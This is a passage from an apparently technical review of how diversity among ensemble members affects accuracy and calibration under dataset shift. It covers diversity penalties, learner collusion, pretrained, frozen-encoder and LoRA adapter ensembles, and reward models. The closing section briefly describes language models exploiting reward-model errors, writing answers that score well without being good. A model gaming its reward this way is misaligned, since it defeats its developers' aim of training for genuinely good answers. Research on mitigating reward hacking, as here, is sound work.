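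The penalties worked as intended, in that ensembles trained with more encouragement were more diverse on test images. But in large networks, the members' average loss rose by more than the diversity did. Ortega and colleagues' 20-layer networks, by contrast, barely became more diverse.

### Why disagreement hurts large networks

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm from encouraging diversity to its effect on predictions that are already confident and correct. If two members give the true class an average probability of 0.6, one could give it 1.0 and the other 0.2 without changing the average. If the average is 0.99, the members can differ by at most 0.02, because no probability can exceed 1. Any larger disagreement must lower the ensemble's probability for the true class. For example, if one of two members at 0.99 drops to 0.5, the ensemble's NLL rises from 0.01 to 0.29.

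Large networks make many confident, correct predictions. An ensemble of 50-layer networks had a confidence above 0.9 on about 55% of ImageNet validation images, and about 95% of those predictions were correct. Small networks make fewer such predictions, so disagreement between ensemble members can do less harm.

A penalty could avoid this harm if it created disagreement only where the ensemble would otherwise be wrong. Abe and colleagues tested this by finding the images on which encouraging diversity had produced the most disagreement, and a standard ensemble usually classified those images correctly. The same was true for small networks and random forests, so disagreement is no better targeted in small networks, but it harms them less.

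One way to aim diversity at errors is to train each new member more heavily on its predecessors' mistakes. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this is likely to teach misleading cues once the members make few mistakes, and describes the general problem of rewarding useful diversity as open.

Abe and colleagues tested their explanation in three other ways:

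- **Unbounded outputs.** They trained large image networks with a squared-error loss, whose outputs are not probabilities, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles.
- **Label smoothing.** Making the networks less confident should have protected them from the penalty. It reduced the harm somewhat, but performance still fell as diversity rose.
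- **Tables instead of images.** On forest-cover records, encouragement harmed networks with eight layers of 1,024 units and helped networks with two layers of 32. Sizes in between gave mixed results.

The squared-error result supports the explanation most directly because the networks were still large. The label-smoothing result is weak support.

Abe and colleagues are less sure why discouraging diversity harms large networks so little. They suggest it may act like using a larger network, because larger networks vary less from one training run to the next. They have not tested this.

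### Members that fake diversity

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) found that training all members on the ensemble's own loss, the case $\gamma=-1$, works worse than training them separately, though it seems the natural choice because engineers care about the ensemble's prediction. On ImageNet, separate training was more accurate for all eight kinds of ensemble tested, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Five ResNet-18s, for example, reached 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained together.

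Their explanation is that members can raise their measured diversity without learning anything different. Suppose two models both predict that a house will sell for £300,000. If one learns to add £100,000 to every prediction and the other to subtract £100,000, their average stays the same but they look very diverse. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

They looked for it in ensembles that predicted numbers from four tables of data, and varied the training smoothly from separate to joint. Three signs appeared as training became almost fully joint:

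- The diversity between members rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's own error.
- Subtracting each member's constant bias, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged, removed about half of the diversity.
- Removing a few members at random greatly increased the ensemble's error, because the remaining members no longer cancelled one another's biases.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jointly trained ensembles also had a much larger gap between training and test loss. Collusion usually appeared only near full joint training, which may be why Abe and colleagues saw ImageNet accuracy fall by just 1.3 points at $\gamma=-0.9$. Jeffares and colleagues prove that going beyond $\gamma=-1$ makes the loss unbounded below, so training can keep lowering it forever by pushing members apart.

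The results for SqueezeNet fit less well with the claim that small networks benefit from encouraging diversity. It is among the smallest networks Jeffares and colleagues tested, yet it lost the most from joint training, falling from 56.3% to 42.7%. Both findings can hold if small networks benefit from moderate encouragement but fail when it is extreme.

Collusion can raise an ensemble's diversity score without improving its calibration, because biases that cancel leave the ensemble's prediction, and so its confidence, unchanged.

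### Varied members or strong members

Combining networks of different designs that perform equally well can add diversity without making the members worse. Abe and colleagues tested this with 304 trained networks from 31 designs for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. They built 1,477 mixed ensembles, each with four randomly chosen networks of similar performance, and compared them with 25 ensembles whose members shared a design.

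When the members were equally good on average, ensembles that mixed designs usually had a slightly lower NLL. But the best ensembles had the best members and were among the least diverse. The pattern was the same on ordinary test images and on shifted ones from CINIC-10, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. Using stronger members improved an ensemble far more than mixing designs did.

This result follows partly from the diversity measure, the Jensen gap, which cannot exceed the members' average NLL. If the average NLL is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.1, however different the members' errors are. This limits how diverse strong members can look. The result shows that stronger members help an ensemble more than varied ones do, but it doesn't show that reducing diversity improves an ensemble.

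Abe and colleagues also varied the members' size while keeping the type of model the same. Among random forests that classify handwritten digits, the best were the most diverse. Ensembles of residual networks improved steadily as their members became wider or deeper. Their diversity rose with size at first and then fell, so beyond a certain size the whole improvement came from better members. In simpler models with random features, diversity peaked at the size where a model can fit its training data exactly.

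### Calibration under shift

Abe and colleagues did not measure ECE on shifted data. They report it only in an appendix, for ResNet-18 ensembles on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where encouraging diversity made ECE worse. On shifted data, they report the accuracy of the penalised ensembles on CIFAR-10.1 and the NLL of the mixed ensembles on several sets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 followed the same pattern as on ordinary images, but that set is a mild shift compared with heavy corruption.

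The ECE result on ordinary images may not hold under shift. The deep ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues trained was already well calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images, so extra disagreement could do little except make it under-confident. On the most heavily corrupted images it was badly over-confident, and extra disagreement could have helped. Abe and colleagues' explanation for the harm also weakens under shift, because fewer confident predictions are correct. But they apply their penalties to training images and give no reason to expect the resulting disagreement to fall on the corrupted images that the ensemble gets wrong.

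These differences help reconcile the study with smaller ones that found gains from training members to differ. Some of the smaller studies used BatchEnsemble, whose members are similar and so have more to gain from this training. Mehrtens and colleagues rewarded disagreement on random noise, where there are no correct predictions to disrupt. Abe and colleagues also did not test methods that act on weights, features or gradients, such as local independence training. Many of the gains in the smaller studies were in ECE on corrupted images. Abe and colleagues acknowledge in their review of earlier methods that training members to differ mostly brings small gains in accuracy but can improve ECE.

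*NeuroTrails* (2025), a later paper, also reports a limit. It trains several branches that share part of one network, and finds that disagreement between them improves performance up to a threshold and then worsens it.

Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, come closer to testing calibration. Their four members share all the weights that extract features from an image and differ mainly in how strongly they use each feature. A penalty encourages each feature to be used by only a few members, and a parameter called temperature, which is unrelated to temperature scaling, controls the penalty's strength. Lower temperatures make the members more diverse in both their weights and their predictions.

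On CIFAR-100, changing this number traded off accuracy against calibration. For a 50-layer network on uncorrupted images, the more diverse of two settings had an ECE of 1.6% and the other had 2.2%, both with an accuracy of 80.8%. They tested corrupted images only at the more diverse setting, which they compared with four-member deep ensembles.

| ECE on CIFAR-100 (%) | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
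|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide 28-layer network, deep ensemble | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 16.7 |
| Wide 28-layer network, shared weights | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| 50-layer network, deep ensemble | 2.6 | 6.4 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| 50-layer network, shared weights | 1.6 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 20.2 |

With the wide network, the shared-weight ensemble was worse calibrated than the deep ensemble on clean images but much better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. At severity 5 it was more accurate (52.6% against 49.0%), and its average confidence was at most 59%, compared with about 66% for the deep ensemble. With the 50-layer network, its ECE under heavy corruption was only about two points lower than the deep ensemble's.

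This comparison cannot show that diversity caused the better calibration. Suteu and Şerban do not report whether their members disagreed more than the deep ensemble's, and the two methods also differ in their weights and training.

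## Ensembles of pretrained models

The members of most ensembles described so far started training from random weights. Engineers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for their own task. If they fine-tune the same foundation model five times, all five members start with the same features. A new random seed changes only the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layers.

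This weakens the usual reason for expecting diversity. Fort and colleagues attributed it to random starts that lead networks into different valleys of the loss, but fine-tuned members all start in the same place. The variance formula from the 2019 benchmark shows what the ensemble can lose. Treat the pretrained model as one of many that a developer could have produced. The total variance $\sigma^2(x)$ then splits into two parts:

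$$\sigma^2(x)=\sigma^2_{\text{fine}}(x)+\sigma^2_{\text{pre}}(x)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{fine}}$ is the average variance between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The rest, $\sigma^2_{\text{pre}}$, is the variance between pretrained models after averaging over many fine-tuning runs of each. The expected improvement in Brier score from an ensemble of $M$ members built on one pretrained model is only $(1-1/M)\,\sigma^2_{\text{fine}}$. If fine-tuning accounted for a quarter of the total variance, five members from one pretrained model would get 20% of the largest possible improvement, while two members from different pretrained models would get 50%.

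### Eight tasks with natural shifts

The broadest test is the July 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues, which used shifts that occur in practice instead of artificial corruption. Half of the shifts were in medical images.

| Images | Classes | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 photographs | 17 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Entity30 photographs | 30 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
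| Wildlife camera photographs | 182 | One set of locations | Other locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Retina photographs | 5 | United States | France and India |
| Mammograms | 4 | One scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type from the first |

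Their introduction also mentions satellite images, but none of the eight datasets contains any.

They trained six network designs from scratch on each dataset. They also fine-tuned four foundation models (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE) on every dataset, and a fifth, BiomedCLIP, on the medical ones. They did this with each of five training losses. Six designs, eight datasets and five losses make 240 networks, and the fine-tuned models add another 180. These add up to the 420 models they report, so they can't include a second copy of any network trained with a different seed.

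That count matters because Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three randomly chosen models. The members trained from scratch therefore differed in design, and the fine-tuned members came from different foundation models. This is the more favourable kind of pretrained ensemble, since both $\sigma^2_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{fine}}$ can contribute to differences among its members. The study does not test the kind that needs fewer resources, in which every member comes from the same foundation model.

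Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever calibration method they applied. The gap was clearest in the Brier score, which also rewards the fine-tuned models' higher accuracy. Model size does not explain the gap, because a network fine-tuned from DINOv2 did better than one of the same design trained from scratch. Ensembling helped both kinds of model, and ensembles of fine-tuned models were the best calibrated overall. The ensemble results appear only in plots, and the researchers did not measure how much the members disagreed, so the results don't show whether differences between members explain these improvements.

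### Calibrating before or after averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues also compared applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging with applying it to the average. Scaling the members first consistently gave lower ECE on shifted images, but scaling the average gave lower ECE on ordinary test images for five of the eight datasets.

This seems to conflict with Rahaman and Thiery, who recommended averaging before calibrating, but they tested mostly on familiar data. As in the earlier worked examples, averaging calibrated members produces under-confidence, which is useful when shift pushes the members towards over-confidence. Engineers should therefore calibrate the members if they expect the data to change, and the average otherwise.

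A further experiment suggests that an ensemble can have too much of this protection. To prepare single networks for shift, the researchers added photographs of textures to the held-out calibration images, about one for every ten ordinary images. They labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class, which raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence. This improved the calibration of single networks under shift on all eight datasets, although the textures were unrelated to the tasks. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shift.

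The textures often made ensembles' calibration worse. They raised ECE on the shifted retina photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, and raised it more on ordinary test images. The confidence explanation predicts this reversal, which Roschewitz and colleagues describe as surprising. The textures lower each member's confidence, and averaging then lowers it further, as happened with Mixup.

Training losses that lower confidence behaved differently. The researchers combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which penalises predictions that put nearly all their probability on one class. On Living17 and Entity30, this halved the ECE of single networks trained from scratch and not calibrated afterwards. Ensembles of networks trained this way were better calibrated under shift than ensembles trained with the standard loss on all eight datasets, but often worse calibrated on unshifted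 images, including mammograms and chest X-rays. Lowering confidence through both training and averaging can therefore improve calibration when the networks are overconfident enough to begin with.

### Separate output layers on one frozen network

Some engineers freeze the pretrained network and train only a new output layer. An ensemble then adds almost no computation, because every member uses the same features from one pass through the large network. But the members can't differ much. With fixed features, the standard classification loss is convex in the output layer's weights, so members can't settle in separate local minima. With a weight penalty, the loss has a single minimum, and every run that trains for long enough ends near it. Members differ only because their training is noisy and stops early.

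Lehmann and colleagues tested such ensembles in August 2026 on satellite and aerial photographs. Of their 16 frozen networks, or encoders, eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one had random filters and served as a baseline. For each of the 15 pretrained encoders, they trained five output layers with different seeds. They then covered the test images with artificial cloud, from about a fifth of the pixels at severity 1 to all of them at severity 5.

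The cloud made the classifiers very over-confident. Across the 16 encoders, average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. At severity 5 the ECE averaged about 0.50, which implies an average confidence of roughly 65%. The table shows the ECE averaged over the encoders in each group and the four classification datasets, and how much the ensemble changed it.

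| Cloud severity | Satellite encoders, one output layer | Change with ensemble | Photograph encoders, one output layer | Change with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The ensembles reduced the satellite encoders' calibration error by about a tenth and the photograph encoders' by almost nothing. On heavily damaged CIFAR-10 images, the four separately trained networks of Zamyatin and colleagues reduced calibration error by more than a third relative to a single network. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the damage differ, but the difference is in the direction the convexity argument suggests.

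The averages also hide uneven gains across encoders. At severity 5, three of the eight satellite encoders produced almost 90% of the group's gain. For one of them, Clay, ensembling cut ECE from 0.73 to about 0.58. For Prithvi, another satellite encoder, ensembling lowered ECE at severities 1 and 3 but raised it at severity 5. Ensembling also slightly worsened calibration for five of the seven photograph encoders at severity 5.

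Even the large gains may not come from averaging. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the single output layer with one optimisation method and the ensemble's members with another. For OLMo-Earth Base, the encoder with the largest gain, the ensemble lowered NLL by 4.7 at severity 5. Averaging nearly identical layers could hardly lower NLL that much, so the second method may have produced less extreme output layers. Lehmann and colleagues do not report how much the five layers disagreed, which would help to separate the effect of averaging from that of the optimisation method.

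Their analysis of the encoders suggests why new output layers cannot fix the problem. They compared each encoder's features for clear and damaged images, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another. The score averaged about 0.82 for satellite encoders and 0.61 for photograph encoders over all types of damage. The satellite encoders' features changed little as the images deteriorated, so the output layer had little information about the damage. About 14% of their predictions on damaged images combined a larger than usual change in features, a confidence above 0.9 and a wrong answer, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders. These are correlations across a small set of encoders, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but few such errors. But all the output layers in an ensemble use the same features, so an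 error that starts in the encoder reaches every member.

Other corrections did not solve the problem either. At severity 3, temperature scaling on clear images left the satellite encoders' ECE at 0.40 and raised the photograph encoders' ECE from 0.24 to 0.25. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

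### Adapters that differ in schedule or in data

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between training an output layer and fine-tuning a whole network. The engineer freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ of a layer and trains a small correction, called an adapter, so that member $m$ uses

$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m$$

$B_m$ has $r$ columns and $A_m$ has $r$ rows, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 weights, while the frozen matrix has a million. Like BatchEnsemble, an adapter ensemble shares one large matrix among its members, but it adds each member's differences to that matrix instead of multiplying by them.

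Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (August 2026) tested these ensembles on crop photographs in *ST-LoRA*. Their networks perform segmentation, classifying every pixel, for example as pepper or background. They took all the members from one training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, repeatedly fell and rose, and they saved the adapters at the end of each cycle. For one network, each saved adapter took up 5.5 megabytes, compared with 432 for a full copy. They compared these ensembles with full-rank ones, built the same way but with every weight free to change.

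Farag and colleagues trained two versions each of an adapter ensemble and a full-rank ensemble. In one version, the members differed only because they came from different points in the learning-rate schedule. In the other, they were also trained on randomly rotated and flipped images. The researchers tested the ensembles, built from a network called SegFormer, on drone photographs of cauliflowers under 80 combinations of shift type and strength. Augmentation improved the adapter ensemble's accuracy and ECE, making it the best calibrated of the four. It also made the full-rank ensemble much better calibrated, at some loss of accuracy. The researchers attribute the better calibration to the added diversity.

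Their own measurements of diversity suggest that augmentation mainly did something other than make the members more diverse. They took these measurements on unaltered images of sweet peppers, with a different network, Mask2Former. The table covers the pixels that show peppers and splits each ensemble's entropy into disagreement between its four members and the members' own uncertainty.

| Ensemble | Members that disagree | Total entropy | From disagreement (JSD) | Members' own |
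|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, schedule only | 6.9% | 0.311 | 0.048 | 0.263 |
| Adapters, schedule and augmentation | 10.2% | 0.525 | 0.079 | 0.446 |
| Full rank, schedule only | 8.9% | 0.230 | 0.056 | 0.174 |
| Full rank, schedule and augmentation | 13.6% | 0.514 | 0.074 | 0.440 |

Augmentation made the adapters disagree more, raising their JSD by about two-thirds. But 85% of the extra entropy, and 94% in the full-rank ensemble, came from individual members becoming less certain. If the cauliflower network responded the same way, most of its improvement in calibration came from its members' lower confidence. Augmentation had a similar side effect in some ensembles trained from scratch.

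The table also shows that the training recipe affected diversity as much as the number of trainable weights did. With augmentation, adapter ensembles and fully fine-tuned ensembles had nearly the same JSD, although the adapters disagreed on the predicted class less often. Without augmentation or a cyclic schedule, the adapters' JSD was less than half that of the fully fine-tuned members (0.037 against 0.086).

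In one comparison on ordinary pepper images, Mask2Former had an ECE of 0.0112 as a single network, 0.0043 as an adapter ensemble and 0.0030 as a full-rank ensemble. Farag and colleagues suspect that the gains from ensembling were limited because the members shared their design, starting weights and augmentation. ECE is very low in this task because most pixels are easily recognised background, so an ensemble could be badly calibrated on the peppers and still have a low ECE.

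The results under shift are harder to interpret. Over 35 altered versions of the pepper images, with both ensembles trained on augmented data, the full-rank ensemble had an average ECE of 0.0196 and the adapter ensemble 0.0295. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in Brier score and NLL were not. Yet Farag and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the adapters had the strongest calibration under nearly all shifts. Their tables also give two values for the adapters' ECE on ordinary images, 0.0026 and 0.0187, with identical Brier scores and NLL. They mention that ECE in segmentation can change with numerical precision, which may explain the discrepancy. The ranking of the two ensembles by ECE is not reliable until the discrepancy is resolved.

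The rank of the adapters also affected calibration. Ensembles with rank 2 became badly calibrated even under mild changes in brightness or colour. Rank 16 was much more stable, and higher ranks gave no consistent further improvement. A higher rank gives members more ways to differ, as in Choi and colleagues' experiments with tables, but it also lets each member fit the task better. Farag and colleagues did not measure disagreement at each rank, so they cannot tell how much each effect contributed.

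They also tested whether the ensemble trained on peppers was less certain about images of tomatoes and cauliflowers. The adapters' total entropy separated cauliflowers from peppers with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.588 for disagreement alone. For tomatoes, disagreement did better than total entropy, at 0.959 against 0.892. Disagreement between adapters evidently carries some information that their individual uncertainty lacks, but not reliably. These tests measured how well the ensemble detects unfamiliar crops, so they do not show whether disagreement improves calibration.

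### Language models and reward models

There is even less evidence on calibration under shift for language models. Adapters were first developed for language models, and researchers have built adapter ensembles to estimate the models' uncertainty. But according to Farag and colleagues, nobody had tested the earlier text-only ensembles under dataset shift. Results from crop photographs may not apply to language models. In the crop experiments, for example, adapting the feed-forward layers worked better than adapting only the attention layers, which is the usual choice for language models.

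An ensemble of language models from different developers would not share one set of pretrained weights, but its members' errors may still be correlated. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models may learn the same mistakes, just as the image networks all relied on a misleading background.

In the missing experiment, researchers would fine-tune one pretrained model with several seeds, fine-tune several pretrained models with one seed each, and measure both disagreement and ECE as the data shift. Neither Roschewitz and colleagues nor Lehmann and colleagues measured disagreement between members. Farag and colleagues did, but not on the same shifted images they used to measure ECE.

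*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), an earlier study of reward models, has nearly this design but does not measure calibration. A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. This shifts the data, because the language model begins to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and some of these may score well without being good. The study compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better, as the variance formula predicts if pretraining contributes a substantial part of the differences between members. Averaging over reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors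 but did not eliminate it.
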